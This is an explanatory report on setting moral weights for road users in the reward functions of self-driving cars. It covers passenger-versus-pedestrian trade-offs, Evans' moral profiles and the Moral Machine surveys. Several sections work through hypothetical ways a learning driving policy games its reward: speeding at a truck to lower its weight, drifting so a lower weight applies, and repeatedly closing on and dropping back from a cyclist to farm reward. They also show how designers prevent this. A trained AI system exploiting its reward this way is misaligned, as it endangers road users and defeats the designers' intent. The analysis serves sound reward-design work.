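The rising weight encourages the car to slow down later. Slowing early is probably better, because it is more comfortable for the passenger and lets the pedestrian see that the car is going to yield.

The rising weight also makes the exchange rate between reward and risk differ from the claim ratio the designer chose. At 30 m, slowing down removes 0.002 of risk and increases the reward by 0.005, which is an exchange rate of 2.5 instead of the chosen 2. The rate is higher because slowing down also lowers the weight from 2 to 1.5. For a truck driver with a claim ratio of 0.8, the same calculation gives an exchange rate of 0.7, so the driver counts for less than the designer intended.

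Giving each person a constant weight and estimating risk well would therefore achieve most of what the rule is meant to do. The car would become more careful as it gets closer to someone because the estimated risk rises, and people with stronger claims to protection would get more of it because their weights are higher.

The better argument for changing a weight with the situation is that a road user's moral claim can change. A pedestrian who steps from the pavement onto a zebra crossing gains priority under the traffic rules. If the designer thinks that priority strengthens the pedestrian's claim, the weight should go up at that moment because of the pedestrian's action, regardless of how far away the car is.

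A risk estimate can make the reward depend on the mass of nearby vehicles even when the weights are fixed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights*, trained a driving policy for a simulated three-lane motorway on which about a quarter of the vehicles were heavy. ("Weights" in the title means mass.) The weights in the reward stayed fixed at 1 for risk, 2 for speed and 0.5 for lane position, with penalties of 100 for speeding and for collisions. The risk term grew with the mass, speed and nearness of each surrounding vehicle.

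In light traffic, this policy had no conflicts (near misses by standard measures). A policy trained with the same method, but with time to collision in place of the mass-based risk, averaged 3.33 conflicts, 1.33 of them with heavy vehicles, and drove more slowly. The comparison can't isolate the effect of mass, because the two risk measures also treat direction and acceleration differently.

The danger that trucks pose to the car is a reason for the policy that Chen and colleagues trained to avoid them, even if the designer thought truck drivers had a weaker claim than the car's passengers. A lower weight for the truck driver would barely change how far the car stays from the truck, since most of the harm in a crash between them falls on the people in the car.

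### What existing designs vary

The proximity cost of de Moura and colleagues varies with the car's movement. Their planner draws a safety zone around the car, which extends sideways by a set distance and forwards by a set distance plus the braking distance. If the planner predicts that somebody will be inside the zone, it adds this cost:

proximity cost = fixed cost + w_v × (relative speed at the next step − relative speed now)

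The relative speed is negative when the car and the other road user are getting closer and positive when they are moving apart. Suppose a car is closing on a pedestrian at 5 m/s, so its relative speed is −5. If it brakes and closes at 3 m/s, the bracket is +2 and the cost falls, whereas if it speeds up and closes at 7 m/s, the bracket is −2 and the cost rises. The numbers would be the same if the car were approaching a truck, so w_v is not a moral weight.

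This planner calculates its actions from a model that looks two seconds ahead, rather than learning them, and this short horizon limits the effect any rising weight could have. In one simulated run, the car swerved around two pedestrians into the opposite lane, where a vehicle was approaching from 80 m away, and hit a wall. Looking one step further ahead produced a safe path but increased computing time from 60 to 802 seconds. If a weight rises only in the last few seconds before an encounter, a car with such a planner may already be committed to a bad manoeuvre.

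Other designs change the balance between safety and progress. *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections* (Li, Hua and Sun, 2024) ties the weight on safety to the time to collision. The weight is one third in calm conditions and rises towards 1 as a collision gets nearer, with the rest split between efficiency and comfort.

They tested a learning planner in a scene with two cars. The ego vehicle entered a junction at 10 m/s, and another car turned left across its path at 13.2 m/s without yielding. With fixed weights of 0.4 for safety and 0.3 each for efficiency and comfort, the ego vehicle almost stopped in the junction. With changing weights, it crossed more smoothly. The only evidence is speed curves from this one scene. The safety weight would have risen the same way for a cyclist or a truck, so the experiment provides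 no evidence about the moral claims of different road users.

*Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* gives pedestrians a weight of 1.0 on the road and 0.5 on the pavement, but these weights are part of the policy's description of the scene, not its reward. The reward does change with the scene. It uses the three safety rules mentioned above and three matching rules for efficiency, such as an empty lane with no crossing ahead. In the densest simulated traffic, the policy trained on this reward collided in 3 per cent of runs when a parked vehicle partly hid the crossing and in 5 per cent when the vehicle hid it fully. A policy trained on an earlier reward based on risk factors collided in 9 and 11 per cent. Each setting had 100 runs, so the difference was six collisions in both cases.

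Removing two of the three safety rules had a far larger effect, with collisions in 97 to 98 per cent of runs in the same traffic. The only remaining rule covered a pedestrian straight ahead, and by the time it applied, the car was usually going too fast to stop. How well a changing weight works therefore depends on which conditions raise it.

In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report the figures that seem to support changing weights most strongly. They train simulated drivers and pedestrians to react to near-collisions as real people do, so that developers can test self-driving cars against them. Their reward has one weight each for avoiding collisions, reaching the goal and moving at realistic speeds. With adaptive weights, 8.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision, compared with 11.2 per cent for the best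 of seven fixed settings and 18.4 per cent for equal weights.

However, these weights change only once per training episode, so they are the same whether the simulated car is near the pedestrian or far away. The training software multiplies each weight by e^(λ × the average size of that part of the reward), where λ sets how fast the weights adapt, and then rescales them to add up to 1. After an episode without a collision, the collision part is zero, so its share of the total weight falls. This may suit a scenario generator, but in the reward for a real car it would make crashes count less as the car drove more safely.

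*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework* goes further in the passenger's direction.

A 2026 framework for passenger-directed autonomous driving changes the reward depending on whether the passenger has asked for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or a stop. It keeps a large collision penalty during fast rides, but the changes are based on the passenger's wishes rather than anyone's claim to safety.

### Weights the car can lower by its own driving

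Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the total reward, including behaviour that only changes a weight. The part of the rule that lowers weights is especially easy to exploit this way. Suppose the school bus is 60 m from an oncoming truck and closing at 10 m/s, which gives the truck driver a weight of 0.7. If the bus speeds up until it is closing at 20 m/s, the weight falls to 0.5.

A good risk estimate would rise by more than enough to offset the lower weight. But Abouelazm and colleagues found in their review that some published rewards measure danger only by the distance to the nearest vehicle or obstacle. Then the danger at 60 m might be 0.030 at either speed, and the weighted cost would fall from 0.021 to 0.015 at the higher speed, so the bus would get a better reward for driving at the truck faster.

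A similar problem arises if the software applies the nearest road user's weight to everyone. Suppose a cyclist with a weight of 1.5 is 3 m to the right of the car, and a truck driver with a weight of 0.8 is 3.5 m to the left. If the car drifts 0.3 m to the left, the truck driver becomes the nearest road user, and the software gives all risk in the scene a weight of 0.8, including the risk to the cyclist. Giving each person a separate weight removes this incentive to drift.

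Even a rising weight on safety can backfire if safety enters the reward as a positive score. In the design by Li and colleagues, the safety score is close to 1 when a collision is far off and lower when it is near. Suppose the safety score is 0.9 around the critical time to collision, and the scores for efficiency and comfort are both 0.5. Just above the critical time, each score has a weight of one third, and the weighted total is 0.63. Just below it, the weight on safety is about 0.75 (with the formula's constant set to 1), and the total is 0.80. A car rewarded directly with this total would gain by moving slightly into danger.

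Li and colleagues use the total to find a balance between the two drivers' strategies, so the effect on their car is less direct. A designer can avoid the problem by writing safety as a penalty that is zero when nobody is at risk, so that a higher weight can only increase the penalty for danger. It also helps to compute the weight from facts the car can't influence, such as the type of road user and who has right of way.

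### Reward loops

A car can also collect reward by repeatedly approaching a road user and dropping back. Suppose it is following a cyclist, and the reward function subtracts the weight for every metre the car gets closer and adds the weight for every metre it drops back. The weight is 1 when the car is 20 m away and 2 when it is 10 m away, and the software uses the weight at the start of each move.

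| Reward for a change in distance | Close from 20 m to 10 m | Drop back to 20 m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight always 2 | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| Weight 1 at 20 m, 2 at 10 m | −10 | +20 | +10 |

The changing weight was meant to protect the cyclist, but it teaches the car to harass them, because the car gains a reward of 10 each time it rushes up to the cyclist and falls back again. It loses no progress, since on average it still travels at the cyclist's speed. Discounting reduces the gain but doesn't remove it. If the reward for dropping back comes two seconds later, at a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, it is still worth 16.4, which leaves a net gain of 6.4.

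The proximity cost of de Moura and colleagues includes a change of this kind, in relative speed, so multiplying it by a changing weight could let the car gain reward from a loop of speeding up and braking. Their fixed cost prevents this if it is large enough. Suppose the fixed cost is −3, w_v is 1, and the car speeds up by 2 m/s under a weight of 1 and then brakes by 2 m/s under a weight of 2. The two steps give rewards of −5 and −2, or −7 in total, while two steps of steady following under a weight of 1 give −6. Without the fixed cost, the car would lose 2 and then gain 4, for a net gain of 2. Evans and colleagues specify that the proximity cost is always negative, so a loop can't produce a net gain because every step loses reward.

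A fixed penalty also has a drawback, because it keeps adding up while the car waits at a crossing for someone to pass. If the wait is long, driving on may lead to a smaller total penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a similar failure in rewards for progress, where a car behind a stationary obstacle may crash into it because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for the crash.

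The basic formula avoids both problems. It penalizes the current level of risk, never gives a reward for reducing it, and applies almost no penalty when the car is standing still and nobody is in danger.

### Potential-based shaping

Sometimes a designer does want to reward changes, because they give the policy something to learn from long before a collision. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without creating loops. The designer gives every situation s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus to the reward at each step:

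bonus = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over two steps, the discounted bonuses add up to (γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁), which is γ²Φ₂ − Φ₀ because the Φ₁ terms cancel. The same happens over any number of steps, so only the potentials at the start and the end affect the total. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total is −Φ₀, whatever the car did in between.

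The weight can even be part of the potential. Suppose the potential near the cyclist is minus the weight times the number of metres by which the gap is below 30 m. If the weight is 1 at 20 m and 2 at 10 m, the potential is −10 and −40 at those distances. Ignoring discounting, the car loses 30 by closing the gap and gains 30 by dropping back, so it can't gain reward by repeating the two moves. This works because the software applies the weights before taking the difference, whereas in the faulty reward it applied a weight to each difference.

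*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the result to potentials that change over time. The software must evaluate each situation's potential at the time the car is in it. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing and their weight doubles, the software uses the old weight for the situation before the step and the new weight for the situation after it.

The guarantee is a problem for moral weights, because a bonus with the same total for every course of action can't change which one is best. On the narrow road, the penalty is 0.012 for passing close and 0.016 for swinging out. If a pedestrian weight of 2 appears only in the potential, both options' totals change by the same amount, and the best policy is still to pass close. The weight might change what the car does if training stops early, but that would be accidental.

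A moral claim therefore has to go into the risk cost itself, where it can change the best policy. Shaping can then help the car learn that policy faster, for example by marking the approach to a cyclist as worth attention before any serious risk appears.

### Sudden jumps

In the design by Li and colleagues, with the constant set to 1, the safety weight jumps from 0.33 to about 0.75 at the critical time to collision, while the weights on efficiency and comfort each drop from 0.33 to about 0.12. A small error in the measured speed could move the car back and forth across this threshold, and the best action might alternate between braking and holding speed.

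This jump occurs because the formula raises the weight according to the critical time divided by the actual time, and that ratio is already 1 at the threshold. Subtracting 1 from the ratio removes the jump, so the weight starts at one third and rises smoothly, reaching 0.75 when half the critical time is left.

Sudden jumps in a weight are harder to avoid when it depends on a category, such as whether a pedestrian is on the pavement or the road. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* replaces yes-or-no conditions with degrees of confidence, because switching abruptly between conditions can make driving brittle. The weights still fluctuated near crossings as pedestrians entered and left, and in one run the car briefly started to move while people were still crossing.

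The trained policy does not calculate the reward while the car is driving, so the fluctuating weights could not have caused that false start directly, but they could have made the right behaviour at crossings harder to learn. The weights would jump in a similar way during training if the software briefly mistook a cyclist for a motorcyclist, or if the moral profile switched at a threshold of passenger risk.

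One remedy is to use two thresholds. The weight might rise when the time to collision falls below 3 seconds and return to normal only when it exceeds 4. This keeps small measurement errors from switching the weight back and forth. But at 3.5 seconds, the weight can be high or normal depending on which threshold was crossed last, so the policy's input must include the current setting. Otherwise, identical inputs would earn different rewards.

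Reward machines build this memory into the reward. They consist of a list of contexts, each with its own reward, and rules for moving between them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes them as a way to adapt rewards across scenarios. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend them as a starting point but warn that splitting driving into specific contexts can lead to over-engineering. A designer would have to write a transition for each way a claim can change.

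A weight can also rise and fall at different speeds. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, a gradual increase over two seconds could use up most of the time the car has to brake. A weight that rises at once and falls slowly would give the pedestrian full protection from the first moment, but the car would be somewhat too cautious after they have left the road.

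## How much risk should passengers bear for people outside the car?

A claim ratio compares someone outside the car with the people inside it, so the designer has to decide how much risk passengers should bear for others. The designer can put passengers first, put people outside the car first, count everyone equally, or limit the risk either group has to bear for the other.

On the narrow road, passing close gives the pedestrian a risk of 0.010 and the passenger 0.002. Swinging out halfway gives each of them 0.0065, and swinging out fully gives the pedestrian 0.002 and the passenger 0.014.

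| Position | Rule | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers first | Minimise the passenger's risk | Pass close |
| Equal weight | Minimise the sum of both risks | Pass close |
| Limits on both sides | Keep each person's risk below 0.008, then minimise the sum | Swing out halfway |
| Outsiders first | Minimise the pedestrian's risk | Swing out fully |

A car that puts its passenger first and a car that weights everyone equally make the same choice here. If swinging out halfway raised the passenger's risk only to 0.003, the sum would be 0.0095 instead of 0.012. The car with equal weights would then swing out halfway, while the car that puts its passenger first would still pass close.

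### Arguments for each side

*All things equal*, an interview study of self-driving car experts, reports that Mercedes-Benz has announced it would put the safety of occupants ahead of other road users. One participant defended this position by arguing that human drivers are selfish by nature, so cars should behave the same way. The premise is doubtful, since Tolksdorf and colleagues cite research in which human drivers put themselves at some risk to benefit others. Even if drivers do protect themselves by reflex, a company with years to plan has less excuse for making the same choice than a driver with half a second to react.

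The main argument for putting outsiders first is that the passengers' trip creates the danger. Many people seem to extend this to blaming the passengers. In seven experiments with 2,668 participants, *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people hold the occupant of a driverless car more responsible for injuring a pedestrian than the passenger of an ordinary taxi, although neither controls the vehicle. This was true even of robotaxi passengers. But if the trip is the reason passengers should bear risk, it applies equally to a taxi passenger and a robotaxi passenger making the same trip, so it is hard to see why the robotaxi passenger should bear more.

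Limits on risk reflect the idea that passengers may owe a pedestrian a slower ride and a little extra risk, but not their lives. They also protect individuals whose interests would be outweighed by those of a larger group in a weighted sum. In ordinary driving, the car can usually respect the limits for both passengers and people outside by slowing down or waiting. In an unavoidable crash, every option may break a limit, so the designer needs another rule for choosing between them.

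### The buyer's dilemma

People may refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice them. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents. In one, 76 per cent of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. Participants approved of cars that minimise deaths and wanted others to use them, but would rather ride in a car that protected them.

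Only 23 per cent of participants approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, so the results are not evidence that people want pedestrians to have a higher weight than passengers. Approval rose with the number of lives saved, which suggests that this number mattered more to participants than whether someone was inside or outside the car.

A law could require all self-driving cars to minimise deaths, but people said they would then be less likely to buy one. Their median likelihood of buying was 21 with such a law and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the switch to safer cars.

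A rough calculation shows how little delay that would take. Suppose 1,000 people a year die when humans drive every car, and a full switch to self-driving cars would cut this to 100. If 59 per cent of cars are self-driving, 469 people die each year. Suppose the law then reduces deaths from self-driving cars by a further 5 per cent. It would still increase total deaths if it lowered the share of self-driving cars by more than about a third of a percentage point, to below 58.7 per cent.

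The warning therefore holds only if the ethical setting affects sales, and newer evidence makes that less certain. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 Korean respondents to choose between cars that differed in price, accident probability, liability, personalisation, and whether they protected the driver or the pedestrian. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on how much respondents valued it. They found cars considerably more attractive when accidents were less likely, and when the manufacturer or software developer was liable instead of the driver.

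Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to picture their own deaths, while Kim and colleagues made the ethical setting one of five features, which is closer to how people shop. But an average effect near zero can also result from opposite preferences cancelling out. Men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver.

The dilemma may also arise only when someone is certain to die. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries about everyday traffic, where any manoeuvre only shifts small risks. The dilemma disappeared in every country. This is encouraging for a designer who wants passengers to accept slightly more risk, since a reward function mostly governs everyday driving. But people may accept a small risk more readily in a survey than in their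 own car.

Another proposal is to have the car choose at random. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) reviews the arguments for self-sacrifice, self-preservation and randomising between them. If a car must kill either its passenger or five pedestrians, always protecting the passenger kills five people, always sacrificing the passenger kills one, and tossing a coin kills three on average. Compared with always sacrificing the passenger, tossing a coin gives the passenger an even chance of survival but kills two more people on average. Randomising might reassure buyers, but pointing out how rarely such a choice would arise may reassure them without the extra deaths.

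### Two moral profiles as algorithms

Evans and colleagues describe two moral profiles for Ethical Valence Theory. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the highest-ranked person outside the car unless doing so would put its passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless doing so would put a higher-ranked person outside the car at severe risk.

For risk-averse altruism, the planner works through these steps:

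1. For every available action, calculate how much each possible collision would change the ego vehicle's velocity and how much harm each party should expect.
2. Keep the actions in which the ego vehicle's velocity change is below the limit for severe injury, which is 7.78 m/s in a frontal crash.
3. If any actions remain, choose the one with the lowest expected harm to the highest-ranked outsider. If several are equally good, choose the one with the lowest expected harm to the ego vehicle.
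4. If no actions remain, choose the one with the lowest expected harm to the ego vehicle.

Threshold egoism swaps the roles of the ego vehicle and the outsiders. The planner picks the best action for the ego vehicle among those that keep harm to higher-ranked outsiders below their limits. If no action does, it minimises the harm to those outsiders. Neither profile involves learning.

### One crash at two speeds

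Evans and colleagues illustrate the profiles with a simulated crash. The self-driving car, a BMW X5, carries a passenger under 18 and two adults. It can go straight and hit a young pedestrian, swerve left into an oncoming Citroën with a young and an elderly occupant, or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian ranks first by valence, the Citroën second and the BMW third.

The planned action succeeds about 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise the car ends up on a neighbouring path, so a car that aims for the pedestrian may still hit the wall or the Citroën. The expected harms below account for this uncertainty and use the simple harm score described earlier.

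| Ego vehicle's speed | Planned collision | Closing speed | Expected harm to ego vehicle | Expected harm to Citroën | Expected harm to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Citroën | 23.1 m/s | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | 14.1 m/s | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 14.2 m/s | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s | Citroën | 14.87 m/s | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian | 5.63 m/s | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
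| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 6.07 m/s | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

The altruist car hits the pedestrian at 15 m/s and the wall at 7.5 m/s, while the egoist car hits the wall at 15 m/s and the pedestrian at 7.5 m/s.

The swap happens because each profile has a priority and an exception to it. At 7.5 m/s, hitting the pedestrian or the wall stays below the limits, so each car follows its priority. At 15 m/s, Evans and colleagues class all three collisions as severe, so the exceptions apply. The altruist car then protects its passengers and the egoist car protects the outsiders, which is the opposite of what their names suggest.

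### Whether the swap discredits thresholds

The swap has the perverse result that driving faster can reduce the expected harm to the passengers or the pedestrian. Under risk-averse altruism, the expected harm to the ego vehicle is 4.86 at 7.5 m/s but 2.46 at 15 m/s. Under threshold egoism, the pedestrian's expected harm falls from 4.51 to 1.57 when the car's speed doubles. If a designer built such a profile into the reward of a learning car, the car could earn more reward by speeding up to trigger the exception.

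The switch is also abrupt: a tiny increase in speed moves the danger from the passengers to a pedestrian who is more likely to be hurt. Just below the limit, the altruist car hits the wall, and its passengers have about a 10 per cent chance of a serious injury. Just above the limit, it hits the pedestrian at nearly 8 m/s, and the pedestrian's chance of a serious injury is about 28 per cent, according to the injury curve in *HABIT*.

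Another problem is that the profile ignores everyone except the two parties it compares. In the example, Evans and colleagues apply the limit to the closing speed, but their written procedure applies it to the ego vehicle's own change in velocity. Under the written procedure, hitting the Citroën at 7.5 m/s is also acceptable, because it changes the heavier BMW's velocity by only 5.1 m/s. The pedestrian's expected harm is 0.56 whether the car hits the Citroën or the wall, so the tie-break selects the option with less expected harm to the ego vehicle, which is 4.08 for the Citroën and 4.86 for the wall. The altruist car would therefore hit the Citroën, with two people inside, to make the crash slightly milder for its own passengers.

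These problems arise mostly because, once a limit is broken, the profiles switch from protecting one side to protecting the other, with nothing in between. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this may look extreme and that many compromises are possible. One is to use a weighted sum when every option breaks a limit. With equal weights for the three parties, the totals at 15 m/s are 14.21 for the wall, 16.71 for the pedestrian and 23.71 for the Citroën. At 7.5 m/s, they are 5.42, 6.71 and 14.40. The wall has the lowest total at both speeds, so the car hits it.

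That choice depends on counting each vehicle as one party. If every occupant counts separately, the three people in the BMW outweigh the pedestrian, and the car hits the pedestrian at both speeds. With a pedestrian weight of 2.5, it would hit the wall again. The designer must still decide how to count people, but the priorities no longer reverse at higher speed.

A car may also rarely be able to make such a choice. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) summarises two objections from philosophers. Davnall argues that emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable crash, because of how vehicles move. Himmelreich argues that a car with enough control to choose what it hits could probably avoid the crash. In the simulated crash, the pedestrian is 7 metres ahead of the BMW's rear axle, less than half a second away at 15 m/s, so a real car would have little time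 to steer precisely.

Limits work better in ordinary driving if they apply to risk, which includes the probability of a collision, than if they apply to severity alone. Nearly any crash on a fast road would be severe, so a severity limit can't distinguish a safe overtaking manoeuvre from a reckless one. On the narrow road, a pedestrian weight of 2 makes the car swing out fully and gives the passenger a risk of 0.014. Limiting the passenger's risk to 0.010 rules out that option, so the car swings out halfway. The weight still favours the pedestrian, but it can't push the passenger's risk above the limit.

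### Egoistic, altruistic and collective driving

The simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three of these positions in ordinary driving. The optimising planner, which doesn't learn, counted risk from the ego vehicle's perspective (the egoistic cost), from the other road users' perspectives (the altruistic cost) or as the average of the two (the collective cost). Of the 683 scenarios, 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of a US motorway.

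The collective cost, which corresponds to equal weights, raised the ego vehicle's risk cost by up to 8.7 per cent over the egoistic setting and lowered the risk cost of each of the other road users by up to 22.3 per cent. It slowed the passengers only slightly. At the T-junctions, the car travelled an average of 51.7 to 52.0 metres with the collective cost, compared with 52.3 metres with the egoistic one.

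The altruistic cost produced the highest total risk. It put the ego vehicle at much greater risk but did not consistently make others much safer than the collective cost did. The ego vehicle also made less progress, travelling as little as 46.4 metres at the T-junctions.

This result seems to be strong evidence against putting outsiders first, but part of it may come from how Tolksdorf and colleagues define a perspective. A perspective includes one party's uncertainty about the other's movements as well as the harm to that party. In altruistic mode, the planner accounts for other drivers' uncertainty about the ego vehicle but treats its own predictions of their positions as exact. It therefore leaves out its own uncertainty as well as its passengers' safety. A planner that used both kinds of uncertainty but counted only harm to outsiders might do better.

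The collective cost's success is also not very surprising, because Tolksdorf and colleagues measured total risk with the same formula that the collective planner minimises. The more useful finding is that the ego vehicle had to give up little. Evidence from Li and Okhrin's learning planner is mixed on whether considerate driving can even lower the car's own risk.

The percentages measure changes in risk cost, not in crashes or injuries, and the simulated traffic did not react to the ego vehicle. On a real road, other drivers might brake when the ego vehicle pulls out, which would lower the risk of an egoistic turn. They might also hesitate when it unexpectedly gives way.

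A car can give full weight to other people's safety without always yielding, because the considerate choice can also depend on how well other drivers can predict what the car will do. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap between two other drivers when it modeled them as able to predict the ego vehicle well. When it modeled them as less certain, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them.

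### Empty vehicles

A robotaxi on its way to pick someone up has no passenger, and a delivery vehicle may never have one. The basic formula already covers this case, because the passenger's term is zero when nobody is inside. On the narrow road, it seems the empty car could swing out fully and leave the pedestrian with a risk of only 0.002.

Even with no passenger, the car must take into account the risk that a head-on crash poses to the oncoming driver, which the example has so far left out. Suppose that driver's risk is 0.001 if the car passes close, 0.003 if it swings out halfway and 0.009 if it swings out fully. The totals for the pedestrian and the driver are then 0.011, 0.0095 and 0.011, so the empty car should swing out halfway.

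Putting passengers first fails when the car is empty. If the software estimates harm from the vehicle's velocity change without checking whether anyone is inside, the car will protect empty seats. In the crash at 15 m/s, an empty BMW with the altruist profile would hit the pedestrian although it had no passenger to protect. If the software does check, and the reward counts only harm to passengers, an empty car has no safety reason to avoid hitting people, because a selfish reward protects outsiders only when avoiding a collision also protects a passenger.

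A limit on passenger risk doesn't apply when the car is empty. An empty car should wreck itself against a wall to avoid seriously injuring someone, since only property is at stake. A car can learn to do this only if its input includes whether anyone is on board and its training includes enough empty trips.

People outside a robotaxi usually can't tell whether it is empty. If it drove very differently when empty, they would find it harder to predict, which could create risk. It may be best for the car to drive much the same way on every ordinary trip and use the greater freedom of being empty only when a collision is close.

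### Hard braking

When a car protects a pedestrian in a way that is worse for its passengers, it usually does so by braking. This is usually only uncomfortable for the passengers, but a violent stop can also injure them, especially if they are standing in a shuttle or not wearing a seat belt. The reward function should count discomfort in its comfort term and possible injury in its safety term, with the passenger's moral weight.

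Suppose gentle braking leaves a pedestrian with a risk of 0.004, and hard braking lowers it to 0.001 but also reduces the passenger's comfort by 0.004. With a pedestrian weight of 1, the car brakes gently, because the safety gain of 0.003 is less than the loss of comfort. With a weight of 2, the gain is 0.006 and the car brakes hard. If the designer thinks discomfort should never outweigh a pedestrian's safety, it is better to lower the weight on comfort, because raising the pedestrian's weight would also make the car expose passengers to more risk of injury.

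MIT Technology Review describes an experiment at Ryerson University in Toronto in which a car learned to brake by deep reinforcement learning. The researchers penalised it for jerky braking and for hitting pedestrians, with a larger penalty for hitting them at higher speeds. In simulations based on real data about pedestrians crossing the road, the car avoided every collision and braked more smoothly than a model that ignored comfort.

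The experiment shows that a comfortable stop and a pedestrian's safety often don't conflict if the car brakes early enough. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs a steady deceleration of 5 m/s² to stop within 10 metres, but only 2 m/s² to stop within 25 metres. Because the car avoided every collision, the experiment doesn't show what it would do if the two did conflict.

An empty car can brake as hard as its tyres allow without hurting anyone inside. But the driver behind may run into it, so the reward function still has to include that driver's risk.

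## Can the weights be taken from what people say they prefer?

A designer who thinks a pedestrian should count for more than a passenger still has to decide how much more, and an obvious way to do that is to ask people. Researchers have tried three ways of turning human judgements into numbers. In a choice survey, many people choose between outcomes, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature of the outcomes mattered to them. In preference learning, people compare pairs of manoeuvres, and software learns a reward function that fits their choices. The third method starts from ethical theories and gives each a share of the vote based on how plausible people find it.

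### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes by far the largest of these surveys. The survey website, which opened in June 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car that was about to crash and could not save everyone. Visitors chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, and so which group of one to five characters would die. The dilemmas varied nine features, including the characters' age, sex, number and social status, whether they were in the car or on foot, and whether they were crossing legally. The team collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

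Visitors to the Moral Machine website most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, although designers of reward functions most need that comparison.

Some preferences varied by region. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence). The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers was about the same in all three clusters.

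A strong preference doesn't imply a large weight. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, which means they spared the young in about three out of four such choices. This measures how often people favour the young, not how much more weight they give them. If everybody thought a child's life counted for 1 per cent more than an adult's, everybody would spare the child whenever nothing else differed, even though the weight ratio would be only 1.01. To find the ratio, a survey has to vary the amount of harm on each side.

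Critics also object that crash dilemmas have little bearing on routine driving, as Roff did about trolley problems in general. Every death in the Moral Machine was certain, and Awad and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. They answer, according to Inside Science, that over millions or billions of ordinary encounters, the way cars distribute risk determines whether more cyclists or more passengers die. They call this the "statistical trolley problem". They are right that the distribution of risk matters, and Goodall's example of the truck and the small car illustrates the same point. But people's answers about certain deaths may not be a good guide to small risks. When Krügel and Uhl asked about small risks in everyday traffic, the usual conflict between the car people approve of and the car they would buy disappeared.

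### The missing option

The Moral Machine also gave visitors no way to say that a feature should be ignored. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran a simpler version with 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. About half had to choose between two groups, and their answers closely matched the original findings. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7 per cent of people without that option saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of people with it chose equal treatment.

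Bigman and Gray reworded the third option for another group, in case people had liked it only because it didn't mention killing. The new version said the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7). The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. This gives some support for a lower weight for rule-breakers, but the majority is narrow and the result again gives no ratio between the weights.

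Treating road users equally doesn't determine what a car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people mainly want impartiality, which only rules out certain reasons for a decision. The car needs a further rule, such as choosing at random, alternating between swerving and staying on course, or always staying on course. Always staying on course was the most attractive of these in their study.

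Moral weights can express impartiality between men and women by giving both the same weight, but they can't express the preference for staying on course. In the basic formula, swerving and not swerving score the same when they carry the same risks, so the designer would have to add a tie-break or a small penalty for swerving.

### From choices to a weight ratio

Choice models can recover a ratio if the survey varies the right quantities. The standard one, the logit model, gives each option a utility, U, and turns the difference in utility into a probability:

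probability of choosing A over B = e^(U_A) ÷ (e^(U_A) + e^(U_B))

Suppose a survey asks people to choose between manoeuvres that carry different risks, measured in units of one in a thousand. Suppose also that the utility fitted to their choices is −0.9 × pedestrian risk − 0.6 × passenger risk. One unit of pedestrian risk then matters as much as 1.5 units of passenger risk (0.9 ÷ 0.6), so the pedestrian's moral weight is 1.5 when the passenger's is 1.

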